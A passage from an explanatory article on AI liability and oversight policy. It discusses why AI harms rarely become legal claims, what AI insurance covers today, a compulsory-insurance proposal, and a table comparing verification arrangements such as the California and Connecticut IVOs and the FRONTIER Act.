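Other harms never become claims. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that under current American law, a plaintiff must generally prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. There may be no established precaution against a new kind of accident. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model wrote the malware, and 200,000 people who each lose a small sum to fraud are unlikely to sue.

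Suppose a model causes $100 million of harm a year, but only a tenth of that leads to payments. A $20 million safeguard that halved the harm would be worth having, but it would save the insurer only $5 million. Trout also recommends holding developers liable without proof of carelessness. This would let courts award compensation for more harms, but it would not help people who cannot trace the cause.

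### What insurers sell today

Current AI insurance policies mostly protect businesses that use AI. HSB, part of the German reinsurer Munich Re, launched one for small and medium-sized companies in March, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. It covers injuries from physical systems that AI controls, property damage from AI-generated instructions, and legal claims over AI-written advertising. HSB's examples include a flood caused by a chatbot's guide to installing an appliance. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

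Other insurers are wary of covering AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for official permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, and another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". Claims can be large even without physical harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar panel company, is suing Google for $110 million over false search results.

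Compulsory insurance would work best for common harms that victims can trace, such as accidents with AI-controlled machines. Insurers would still need someone to inspect the models, but an assessor working for an insurer would have much less reason to favor the developer than one the developer pays. For the worst disasters, it would be safer to pay assessors from a levy and assign them to developers, because an insurer has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit.

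### The arrangements side by side

The table sets these arrangements beside the IVOs in California, Connecticut and the FRONTIER Act.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Who pays | Access | Who sees the results | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator contracts | Binding only between the parties | Developer or donors | Set by the contract | Usually the public, after redactions | Bad publicity |
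| Frontier Model Forum | None | Members | What members choose to share | Mostly members | Expulsion at most |
| ISO certification | Voluntary | Company | Procedures and records | Customers see the certificate | Loss of the certificate |
| CEN-CENELEC standards | Optional way to comply with EU law | Company | Depends on the EU rule | Regulators, on request | Public fines for breaking the law |
| White House accord | None | Developer | Set by the developer and auditor | Board committee | None |
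| Compulsory insurance (proposed) | Required by law | Developer, through premiums | What the insurer demands | Insurer | Higher premium or refusal of cover |
| California IVO | Voluntary | Developer | Set by agreement | State gets a general yearly report | None |
| Connecticut IVO | Voluntary | Presumably the developer | Set by agreement | A court, in some injury cases | Suspended verification |
| FRONTIER Act IVO (proposed) | Required for very large developers | Developer | Legal right to records, staff and systems | Government in full; public after redactions | Up to $1 million a day for refusing to cooperate |
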